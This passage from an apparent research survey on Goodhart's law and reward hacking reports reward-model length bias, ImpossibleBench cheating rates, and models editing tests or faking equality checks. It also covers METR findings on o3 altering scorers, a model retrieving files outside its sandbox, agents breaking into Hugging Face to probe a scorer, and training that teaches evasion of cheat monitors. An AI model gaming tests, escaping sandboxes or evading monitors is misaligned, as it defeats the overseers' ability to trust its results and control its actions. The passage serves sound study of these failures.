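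Researchers could settle that by lengthening a set of answers by different amounts, without adding information, and having both the reward model and people judge every version. They would compare the padded answers with naturally long ones.

| Explanation | Lengthened, within the usual range | Lengthened, beyond the usual range | Naturally long, within the usual range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal | Score and quality rise | Score rises, quality does not | Score and quality are higher |
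| Causal | Score rises, quality does not | Score rises, quality does not | Score and quality are higher |

The last column is the same in both rows, so records of ordinary answers can't distinguish between the explanations. *CoLD* (2025) makes a related point about reward models that score steps in mathematical reasoning. It draws separate arrows from correctness and length to the score, and argues that isolating the effect of length requires a counterfactual in which correctness stays fixed.

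In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran something close to the first part of this experiment. For problems from GSM8K, they had a language model write a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184) and a longer version of the correct one (477). They then measured how often five reward models preferred each correct version to the incorrect answer. If length had no influence, the two rates would be the same.

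All five models showed a significant difference, but not in the same direction. An older model built on DeBERTa usually preferred correct answers to incorrect ones when the correct answers were long, but did no better than chance when they were short. Several newer models penalized length, sometimes enough to prefer a short wrong answer to a long right one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this may have overcorrected. Training a language model on scores that penalize length could reward it for leaving out useful reasoning.

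*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also reports that ordinary reward models gave lower scores to longer answers in mathematical reasoning. The answers differed naturally in length, so part of the pattern could come from harder problems needing longer answers. Fein and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of a direct effect because they changed the length themselves, although rewriting an answer may also change its style. They didn't ask people whether the longer explanations were more helpful, and they tested only one degree of lengthening. Their results show that length affects the score, but not whether the extremal or causal label applies.

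Length is one of several such features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also measures biases linked to the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text. Fein and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent on average when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty.

They reduced some of these biases by changing the reward model itself. To correct for length, they averaged its internal activations over long correct answers and over short ones, subtracted one average from the other, and removed the resulting direction from the activations before the model computed its score. This narrowed the gap between long and short answers without making the model less accurate on the short ones. Similar corrections worked for expressions of uncertainty and for the order of the answers. Biases towards agreeing with the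 user, or towards the writing style of particular language models, were harder to remove because no single direction captured them.

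## Do more capable models exploit their proxies more?

A claim that "stronger" systems exploit their proxies more can mean three things. "Stronger" may refer to the amount of search, such as the number of samples or training steps, which can lower the true result even if the model stays the same. It may refer to capability, meaning how well the model can carry out a task. Or it may refer to the actions available to the model, which depend on the tools and permissions developers give it. Any language model can pad its answers to score higher with a reward model that rewards length, but altering the tests that score a program takes some programming knowledge and permission to edit the files.

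A new language model is usually more capable than its predecessor, has had more reinforcement learning and works with more tools, so comparing the two rarely shows which change caused a difference in how much they exploit their proxies.

### Two sizes of language model

Gao and colleagues tested the effect of capability by varying the size of the policy, the language model that writes the answers. They optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model, using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. A second experiment with a 3-billion-parameter reward model gave similar results.

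The larger policy started with a higher goal score and gained less from optimization. Both policies reached their highest goal score at almost the same KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues had thought the larger one might overoptimize sooner. The gap between proxy and goal scores, which indicates how far a policy exploits the reward model's errors, was also nearly the same. The larger policy changed more slowly, with a lower KL divergence after the same number of reinforcement learning steps.

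This kind of training may work like Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior. Tilting, the idealized form of such training, reweights answers by their scores in the same way for large and small models. The larger model differs only in its starting probabilities, which match human demonstrations more closely.

Two sizes, a factor of five apart, are thin evidence for a general rule. Both policies could also do nothing except write text.

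### Agents that switched strategy as they grew

Earlier the same year, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) had reached a less reassuring result in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and insulin treatment, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They used nine flawed proxies and varied the agents' parameter counts by factors of 100 to 10,000. Larger agents generally earned more proxy reward, but for five of the nine proxies they earned less true reward. For four of those five, the true reward fell suddenly once agents reached a certain size.

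| Flaw in the proxy | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right quantities, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Different quantities | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Right quantity, measured in only one place | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One of the sudden cases rewards average speed although the designers want short commutes, the same flaw as in the traffic task that Laidlaw and colleagues used. Small networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slows the other traffic a little, and only larger networks blocked the on-ramp.

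This raises the proxy and harms the goal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one wants to join. If it merges, all 21 travel at 18 metres per second and take 100 seconds to cover 1,800 metres. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 20 metres per second and take 90 seconds, but the stopped car takes an hour. The average speed rises from 18 to about 19 metres per second, while the average trip lengthens from 100 to 257 seconds.

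Even a tiny network can stop a car by outputting "brake" at every step, so the smaller agents could probably have carried out this exploit, but their training did not lead them to it.

Making agents larger did not lower their true reward in Riverraid. One proxy rewarded survival and penalized shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger agents trained on this proxy shot less but flew better, and they scored more because they lived long enough to pass more checkpoints.

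How to interpret the insulin result depends on whose goal counts. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and the "true" reward was the expected cost of treatment. Larger agents reduced the risk further but used more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues assumed, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units. The larger agents' treatment cost more overall, but many patients would still prefer it.

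### Why both results can hold

Gao and colleagues compared policies at the same KL divergence, whereas Pan and colleagues compared agents after training. An agent that is better at raising its proxy may move further along the same curve of true reward against divergence, past the peak. It would then look no worse than a smaller agent at equal divergence, but much worse at the end of training. The range of sizes also matters, because an experiment with only two sizes could easily miss a sudden change of strategy.

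What an agent can do or observe can also affect the true reward when the proxy reward barely changes, so higher proxy scores don't explain every drop in true reward. Pan and colleagues varied how finely the traffic agent could control its acceleration, while keeping the network the same size. With finer control, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant and the true reward fell. In the epidemic simulation, more testing gave the agent better information about infections. The proxy reward again stayed similar, and the true reward fell slightly.

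The amount of search can have an effect separate from that of network size. In Riverraid, true reward did not fall as networks grew when the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. Longer training on that proxy raised true reward at first and then lowered it.

### Coding tasks that no honest solution can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often language models exploit the tests that score their code. They took programming tasks with a written specification and tests, then altered the tests to contradict the specification. If a function should return 2, for example, the altered test might require 3. In a "conflicting" version, they also kept the original test, so the same input had to give two different results.

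The standard instructions were to follow the specification, leave the tests alone and stop if the tests were wrong. Any program that passes the tests has violated the specification, so the pass rate measures how often models cheat. The tasks were 349 repairs to real software projects, from the SWE-bench benchmark, and 103 self-contained algorithm problems from LiveCodeBench.

More capable models generally cheated more. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the eight models cheated 38 per cent of the time on average. GPT-5, the best performer on the original tasks, cheated on 54 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50 per cent and OpenAI's o3 on 49 per cent, while GPT-4.1 rarely did. When a single test was wrong, GPT-5 cheated 76 per cent of the time. Within the Claude family, however, the newer, more capable Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than Sonnet 3.7.

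To pass, a model has to both try to cheat and succeed:

cheating rate = share of tasks where it tries × share of those attempts that succeed.

Suppose an older model tries to cheat on 60 per cent of tasks and succeeds half the time, so it cheats successfully on 30 per cent of tasks. A newer model tries on 40 per cent and succeeds nine times out of ten, so its rate is 36 per cent, even though it is less inclined to cheat. A rate that rises with capability may therefore reflect only greater skill. A falling rate probably reflects less inclination to cheat, because a more capable model is unlikely to be worse at cheating when it has the same opportunities. The fall among Claude models is therefore better evidence about their tendency to cheat than the general rise is about the other models' tendency.

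A lack of skill seems to limit cheating. Models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a shortcut may require understanding the code.

The instructions also affected the rate when the model stayed the same. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 92 per cent under looser instructions to 1 per cent under the strictest ones, and o3's fell from above 85 per cent to 33 per cent. Instructions mattered less on the harder SWE-bench tasks, where looser ones raised GPT-5's rate only from 54 to 66 per cent.

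Part of this effect may come from ambiguous instructions. The loosest instructions were to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which is impossible when the two conflict. Passing the tests in those cases may have been a guess at what the user wanted. That explanation is much less plausible under the strict instructions.

Zhong and colleagues also varied which actions the models could take. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also made models worse at the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and worked especially well for Claude Opus 4.1. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, more than 79 per cent of the Claude models' cheating consisted of editing tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, some of which need no access to the test files. In one case, GPT-5 created a value that counted as equal to any string, which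 let its code pass two contradictory tests.

Letting models end a task by flagging it for a person can also reduce cheating. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, but Opus 4.1's changed much less.

### Cheating rates across Claude models

Anthropic has run its own test with impossible coding problems on successive Claude models. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card (the testing report published with the model), gives the rates for that model and for Claude Opus 4.6. The website All Things How gives the rates for Claude Opus 4.7.

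| Model | Cheating rate, no extra instruction (%) | Cheating rate, told not to cheat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0 | 37.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0 | 12.5 |

Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Mythos Preview described it as the company's most capable model to date, yet it cheated less than Opus 4.6 under both conditions. It also cheated less on impossible tasks that involved operating programs through a screen. With an instruction not to cheat, Mythos Preview's cheating rate on these tasks fell from 13.3 to 3.8 per cent, while Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0 to 31.6 per cent.

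Without extra instructions, Opus 4.7 cheated as often as Opus 4.6, but telling it not to cheat reduced its cheating much more. A developer who measured only the rate with that instruction would see a large improvement that users who never thought to forbid cheating would not get.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight. All the rates are multiples of 2.5 per cent, which would fit 40 attempts per condition. If so, 45.0 and 37.5 per cent differ by only three attempts, which could easily be chance. The ten-attempt difference between 37.5 and 12.5 per cent is harder to attribute to chance. Anthropic (2025) also corrected the impossible-task figures it had published for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

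Later models don't show a steady decline on every measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that the model had the best results so far on the company's automated behaviour audit. But when the answers to a coding task had leaked into its working environment, Opus 5 used them without telling the user significantly more often than its successor did.

That comparison comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The new model used leaked answers about as often as models before Opus 5. In its training environments, it successfully cheated at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. But one tendency grew during the same training run, when some environments accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials. Related cheating then spread to environments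 that were not part of the training. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from later runs.

The low rate in training environments is hard to interpret because it depends on the environments as well as the model. If developers repair an environment that is easy to exploit, successful cheating falls even if the model is just as inclined to try. Cheating is obvious when a model passes an impossible task, but on other tasks a low rate may also mean that some cheating went unnoticed. When Zhong and colleagues used Claude models to look for cheating in records of SWE-bench runs, the models caught only 42 to 65 per cent of known cases. A model may also cheat less when it recognizes a test.

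The fall in prompted cheating still shows that training can reduce a known form of cheating while capability rises, at least in the developer's own tests.

### Reachable exploits and the tendency to use them

An agent given more tools can still do everything it could do before, so the added abilities may create new exploits but can't remove existing ones. These abilities can also be hard to take away. Anthropic notes that if developers block a model's access to the terminal, it may still find a way to run code through the browser.

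An external tester gave Fable 5.1 a compiler that ran outside the model's sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In one of thousands of trials, the model submitted code that retrieved files from outside the sandbox. The tester repaired the flaw after finding that the earlier Fable 5 had done the same. The exploit required both a model that could write such code and a compiler that would run it.

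*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that exploits escalate as models become more capable. Models first exploit surface features such as length, then fabricate reasoning, then manipulate the evaluator, and finally tamper with tests or other parts of the environment. This ordering of the examples is plausible, but it reflects what models can access as well as how capable they are. A chatbot that can only write text cannot rewrite its tests, however capable it is. A program evolved by GenProg deleted its answer files after a random edit, with no understanding of what they were.

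There is therefore fairly good evidence that capability widens the range of exploits available to a model, although skill and access are hard to separate, but only weak evidence that capability alone makes a model more inclined to use them. Changing only the instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 to 1 per cent, and some newer Claude models cheated less than older ones. Where the tendency to cheat did grow, as with credential guessing, training had rewarded it. To isolate the effect of capability, researchers would need to give models of several sizes the same training and tools, then count both failed and successful attempts to cheat.

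## Must a system model its evaluator to game it?

A system can game its evaluator without modeling it. GenProg's search, for example, deleted its answer files without having any model of the scorer. A system that does model its evaluator can do more, because it can find flaws deliberately and adapt when someone fixes them. In many cases of adversarial Goodhart, however, a person exploits the proxy and the learning system is the victim.

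### Campbell's law and cobra effects

Manheim and Garrabrant call it adversarial misalignment when an agent with its own aims selects "knowing the regulator will apply different selection pressure" through the proxy. They link this to Campbell's law, the social scientist Donald Campbell's claim that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor.

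In their model, the regulator's proxy is the goal plus an error, as before. The agent has an unrelated goal H and favours options for which H times the error is high. Suppose an employer hires by test score, and a recruitment agency earns a different commission on each candidate. The agency can tell whose scores are too high or too low for their ability. It puts forward high-commission candidates whose scores are too high and low-commission candidates whose scores are too low, and holds back the rest.

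Let ability, error and commission be independent and standard normal. The average commission is zero across all the candidates the agency puts forward but 0.77 among those who score 3, so the employer's own selection now earns the agency money. The employer loses nothing yet, because candidates who score 3 still have an average ability of 1.5.

The loss comes when the agency is more selective, because its selection makes an ordinary regressional error worse. If it puts forward only candidates whose commission times error exceeds 1, about one in ten, the variance of the error among them rises from 1 to about 2.3. The best straight-line prediction of ability then rises by 0.3 points for each extra point on the test, instead of 0.5.

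In cobra effects, the regulator pays for the proxy, M, so the agent's new goal is its old goal plus M. In a "normal" cobra effect, the agent then changes something the regulator overlooked or assumed to be constant, as the breeders did with the supply of cobras. In a "non-causal" one, the agent only selects. For example, a school paid by its average exam mark might enter only its strongest pupils.

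Adversarial misalignment and cobra effects differ in what the agent has to know. The agency's scheme depends on knowing that the employer picks by test score. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives a real case from electricity markets that set prices by a known optimization method. A power plant owner can predict how the market will respond, and so can time maintenance to move the price, as Enron legally did. A cobra breeder needs to know only that dead cobras earn money. Reinforcement learning is closer to the breeder's case, since training rewards the model for its score whether or not the model represents where the score comes from.

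### People who adapt to a classifier

Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so an admissions office might count the books in each applicant's home. Parents who find out can buy books that no one will read. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting people. Contestant sees the rule and may then change his features, at a cost that both players know. Jury wants to accept exactly the people who qualified on their original features.

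Contestant's payoff is 1 if Jury accepts him and −1 if not, minus the cost of any changes he makes to his features. Acceptance is therefore worth 2 more than rejection, and he changes his features only if doing so gets him accepted and costs less than 2. Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 20, and those above 10 are qualified. If raising a score costs 1 per point, applicants will raise their scores by up to almost 2 points to be accepted. A cutoff of 10 then admits everyone who started above 8, and a cutoff of 12 admits everyone who started above 10.

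| Published cutoff | Cost per point | Who gets in | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | too high for anyone to adapt | above 10 | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | above 8 | 10% |
| 12 | 1 | above 10 | 0% |
| 12 | 2 | above 11 | 5% |
| 12 | 0.5 | above 8 | 10% |

The learner in this example is a single number, but people still game it. Shifting the cutoff helps only if Jury's estimate of the cost of gaming is roughly right, so here the evaluator needs a model of the people it evaluates.

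The shifted cutoff also forces qualified applicants who score between 10 and 12 to spend up to 2 each to get in. And if half the applicants pay 1 per point while the other half pay 0.5, no single cutoff sorts everyone correctly. A cutoff of 12 admits unqualified applicants from the second group who score between 8 and 10, while a cutoff of 14 rejects qualified applicants from the first group who score between 10 and 12. Either way, 5 per cent of decisions are wrong.

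Hardt and colleagues prove that shifting a cutoff is nearly optimal for a broad class of costs they call separable, where each state has its own cost and moving to a more costly state costs the difference, as with buying books. For costs in general, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. They also tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a modelled cost for spammers. It beat a standard classifier even when they assumed only a little gaming and got the cost somewhat wrong.

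Charles Goodhart has worked on the same problem for forecasts. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) consider a model that is trained on clean data but whose inputs agents can later manipulate at a known cost. If costs are quadratic, the resulting bias is proportional to the sum of the squared slopes, where a slope is how much the forecast rises per unit of an input.

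Suppose the forecast rises by b, the slope, for each unit of an input, and the agent gains 1 for each point of forecast but loses ca²/2 by changing the input by a. The agent's net gain is greatest at a = b/c, which raises the forecast by b²/c. With c = 1, the agent inflates the forecast by 4 if it uses one input with a slope of 2, but by only 2 in total if it uses two inputs with slopes of 1. Strategic behavior is therefore a reason to use ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes squared slopes and that statisticians normally use to prevent overfitting.

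In this simple version, every agent inflates the forecast by the same amount. The forecasts are too high but in the right order, and anyone who knows the cost can subtract the excess. This fails when agents' costs differ, as it did for the cutoff. Hennessy and Goodhart warn that standard penalties are inappropriate when the cost depends on the percentage change in an input. They propose instead to change the training data as agents would in response to each candidate set of slopes, and then evaluate the slopes on the manipulated data.

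### Gaming or improvement?

Hardt and colleagues assume that adapting to the rule never makes anyone more qualified. That is a fair assumption about unread books, but an applicant who responds to an exam by studying has also become a better student. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, separate the two responses by their effect on the goal. The improvement that a rule produces is

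E[G after people adapt] − E[G before].

If this is positive, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming.

Their running example is a software company that favours applicants with many open-source contributions. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute only to get the job still become more skilled. If skill leads to contributions but contributing doesn't build skill, the same behaviour is gaming. To tell the two cases apart, the company has to know whether contributing builds skill, because the applicants' motive is the same in both.

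Even that is not quite enough, because the effort each action takes also matters. Suppose an employer looks only at a test score. Practice raises skill, and skill raises the score, but the score has no effect on skill. Miller and colleagues show that people may still practise if practice makes the score easier to raise. Under suitable assumptions about effort, for example, applicants in their model raise their score by 1 and their practice by 0.5, so average skill rises by 0.5. If practice and test preparation instead compete for time, the same rule can lower practice and skill by 0.5.

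Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering the causal structure that links the features to the goal. Their proof shows that anyone who could reliably design such rules could use a series of them to work out that structure. Past data on applicants don't normally reveal it, because causation in either direction produces the same correlation. An employer that rewards punctuality may expect higher productivity, but Miller and colleagues cite evidence that it doesn't follow.

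This makes the human cases look much like causal Goodhart, except that a different person intervenes. The adversary intervenes because they know the rule, but whether the intervention does any harm depends on the causal diagram.

### What would show that a learner models its evaluator?

When the learner itself is the adversary, its behaviour could come from at least three processes, and a high score doesn't distinguish between them.

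| Process | What the learner needs | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Blind search | Variation and a score | The exploit spreads only after the scorer has rewarded it |
| Response to signs of evaluation | A cue that separates tests from ordinary use | Behaviour changes when researchers change only the cue |
| Reasoning about the scorer | A representation of how scoring works | Behaviour follows a description of the scorer, even a false one |

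Ofria's digital organisms responded to test inputs without any representation of a test, so a response to cues is weak evidence of reasoning. Researchers can get stronger evidence by giving a model a false description of its scorer. Suppose the scorer rewards length, but the researchers tell the model that it rewards citations. A model that has only learned to write long answers will keep writing them, while one that reasons about the scorer should add citations and lose points as a result.

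When a model exploits a scorer it has never encountered on the first attempt, that is also evidence that it did not find the exploit by blind search. A model's written chain of thought is more direct evidence, but only to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its answer.

### From weak models to visible cheating

Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that their scaling laws might break down once models could use such strategies. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which described models from several developers that altered scoring code or looked for stored answers.

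Most of METR's examples come from OpenAI's o3. An early version cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a large collection of METR's tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common (at least 30 per cent of runs) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, and in one RE-Bench task the model eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests this may be mainly because the model could see the whole scoring function in the RE-Bench tasks. It also notes that these tasks are harder and gave the model different tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the scorer.

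No training took place during these tests, so selection on METR's own scorers cannot explain the exploits. The model either worked them out from the code it could see or had acquired a habit of looking for them in earlier training. One task suggests habit, because the model often wrongly assumed that the answers were available and wrote code to read them. A model can evidently act on a mistaken belief about its evaluator. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking, though it acknowledges that the label is debatable when there are no answers to read.

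METR also asked o3 whether one of its plans fitted the user's intention. It answered "no" ten times out of ten, although on some other tasks it reliably said its exploits were what the user wanted. Older systems could not have given either answer. An agent that exploited the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game were or how people intended it to be played. But o3's "no" shows only that it could recognize the exploit as unintended when asked afterwards, not that this recognition played any part in its choice of the exploit.

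Instructions made little difference on one optimization task. METR ran the model 20 times with each wording and counted how often its first response contained a plan to cheat. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces some of the figures. The model planned to cheat in 80 per cent of runs with the original wording, and in 95 per cent when the instructions asked for only the methods that the designer probably intended. That gap is only three runs, too few to suggest that the request backfired. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, the model still planned to cheat in 14 runs out of 20. Instructions had a much larger effect on GPT-5 in *ImpossibleBench*, so the weak effect seen here is not universal.

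People who attempted METR's tasks were paid more for better scores, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way. But they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clocks late, and a few did that.

The best evidence that models reason about the scorer comes from what they wrote before acting. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR built a classifier to look for reward hacking in o3's chain of thought, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries. METR read the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random ones, and confirmed that the classifier had found real reasoning about how to cheat. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), models that needed to reason to use a clue almost always revealed it in their chain of thought. For complicated exploits, then, a chain of thought that never mentions the scorer is some evidence that the model was not reasoning about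 it.

In another 2025 study, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about possible exploits, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's production training. Under some conditions, a model that learned to use the exploits also became deceptive and took actions resembling sabotage in other settings. Wang and colleagues interpret such findings as a sign that models learn a general strategy in which they represent the evaluator as separate from the task.

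Another possible explanation is that training strengthens a broad tendency to break rules, which would spread to other settings even if the models did not represent any particular evaluator. Testing the models with false descriptions of a scorer could help tell the two explanations apart.

### The evidence from 2026

Cheating has since become common enough to affect how researchers measure ability. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR reported that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted runs in which the model cheated.

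Suppose, for example, that a model solves 40 per cent of eight-hour tasks honestly, passes another 20 per cent by cheating and fails the rest. If cheating counts as success, the model passes 60 per cent, and its horizon is longer than eight hours. If cheating counts as failure, it passes 40 per cent, and its horizon is shorter. If researchers discard the runs with cheating, it passes half of those that remain, and its horizon is eight hours. None of the three methods is clearly right, because nobody knows how many of the tasks it cheated on the model could have solved honestly.

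In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, not stealing the answers.

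If METR is right about why the agents investigated their scoring, the behaviour is hard to explain without some representation of the scorer. Information about scoring earns no points by itself, and is useful only to an agent that can later act on it. Earlier training could have rewarded such investigation often enough to make it a habit, as with o3's search for answers that didn't exist, but it would still be a habit of modelling evaluators. METR inferred the agents' purpose from their behaviour and reasoning in a single incident, which is little evidence of how often agents behave this way.

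### Is "adversarial" a separate kind of failure?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad because it covers any way in which someone can give an agent the wrong incentives. The post suggests separating cases where the highest reward is in the wrong place from cases where it is in the right place but the incentives along the way point in the wrong direction.

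The author's example of the latter is a tax of 10 per cent on incomes up to some level and 15 per cent on the whole of any higher income. If the boundary is $50,000, someone who earns exactly that keeps $45,000. Someone who earns $51,000 keeps only $43,350, and would need to earn about $52,900 to keep $45,000. High earners still end up with more, but people near the boundary have a reason to earn less. A learner that improves in small steps could get stuck at the boundary without deceiving the tax office or having a model of it.

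A second complaint is that the other variants describe relationships between quantities, whereas this one describes who is acting. The post's author has largely accepted the mixture because no single formalism seems to cover Goodhart's law. Other accounts leave intent out. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* defines a failure as a change to one variable that has a worse effect on another than expected, so that in hindsight a different intervention would have been better. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, treats the evaluator as one component of an AI research system and the problem as the gap between its score and true quality. He calls the evaluator the component "most exposed to gaming", simply because the system optimizes it directly.

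If two agents delete the same answer files, one through a random edit and the other after reading the scoring code, the proxy has the same value in both cases, and so does the goal. We therefore don't need to know the agents' intentions to measure how wrong the score is.

Manheim goes further in a reply under the same post, saying that all multi-agent failures are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. In his paper, he argues that every agent works with a simplified model of its surroundings, including the other agents. Any opponent that succeeds does so by pushing the victim's model into a region where it is noisy, extrapolates badly or gets the causes wrong.

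Manheim also describes failures with several agents and no adversary, which he calls accidental steering. Two sellers' programs on Amazon once based their prices on each other's, until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars. If one program charges 0.99 times the other's price, and the other charges 1.25 times the first's, both prices rise by about 24 per cent each round, and a $50 book passes $20 million after 61 rounds. Neither program's goal conflicted with the other's, and a model of the other program would have prevented the failure.

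*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) replies that over-optimization is a useful way to view some multi-agent risks but doesn't capture all of them. For Goodhart's law, though, Manheim's reduction looks right as an account of how a proxy and a goal diverge. The agency's scheme worsened a regressional error, and unread books are a causal failure. But the reduction leaves out that an opponent, unlike a random error, may change when someone starts to correct for it.

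### Secrecy, randomness and a second measure

A flaw's rarity offers some protection against blind search. If one output in a million exploits the flaw, best-of-1,000 has about a 0.1 per cent chance of drawing such an output. A model that can read the scoring code and recognize the flaw might produce one on the first attempt. The number of samples or the KL divergence then no longer indicates how close the system is to failure.

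Hiding the scorer restores part of that protection. It doesn't stop blind search, which needs only scores, but it leaves a model that reasons about the scorer with less information. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but also made honest work somewhat less successful. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions, though they allow that some problems may require it. The Hugging Face attack raises another problem, since hiding a scorer gives a capable agent a reason to look for it.

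Randomness can help even when the rule is public. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) suggests that randomized rules could resist gaming without losing accuracy. In the cutoff example, suppose Jury announces that it will draw the cutoff at random between 8.9 and 11.1 after applicants have settled on their scores. An extra point then raises the chance of acceptance by at most 45 percentage points. That increase is worth at most 0.91, but the extra point costs 1, so nobody adapts. About 3 per cent of decisions are wrong, compared with 10 per cent for a fixed cutoff of 10, and qualified applicants don't have to spend anything.

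A fixed cutoff of 12 makes no mistakes in the same example, so randomness gives up some accuracy to reduce the burden on applicants. Randomness also works only if the number of attempts is limited. An unqualified applicant who scores 9.5 gets in 27 per cent of the time, but with ten attempts and a new draw each time, the chance of getting in at least once rises to 96 per cent. Ofria's organisms also benefited from repeated chances when they performed a task only half the time.

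Garrabrant's remedy for regressional Goodhart was to add a second measure whose error is independent of the first's. Suppose a second check catches 90 per cent of the exploits that fool the first. If a system finds exploits without considering the second check, a tenth of those that fool the first will get through. If it knows 20 such exploits and can predict which ones the second check would miss, it has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, assuming the check catches each independently. The second check is as accurate as before, but the system now selects exploits that both checks miss.

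Training can produce the same result without any prediction. METR warns against penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, because this also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. It cites OpenAI's finding that such training sometimes led models to cheat in ways that were harder to detect. METR would prefer that developers use the monitor to find exploits and then fix the scoring function. The reward then doesn't depend on the monitor's verdicts, so training does not select for behaviour that evades the monitor.
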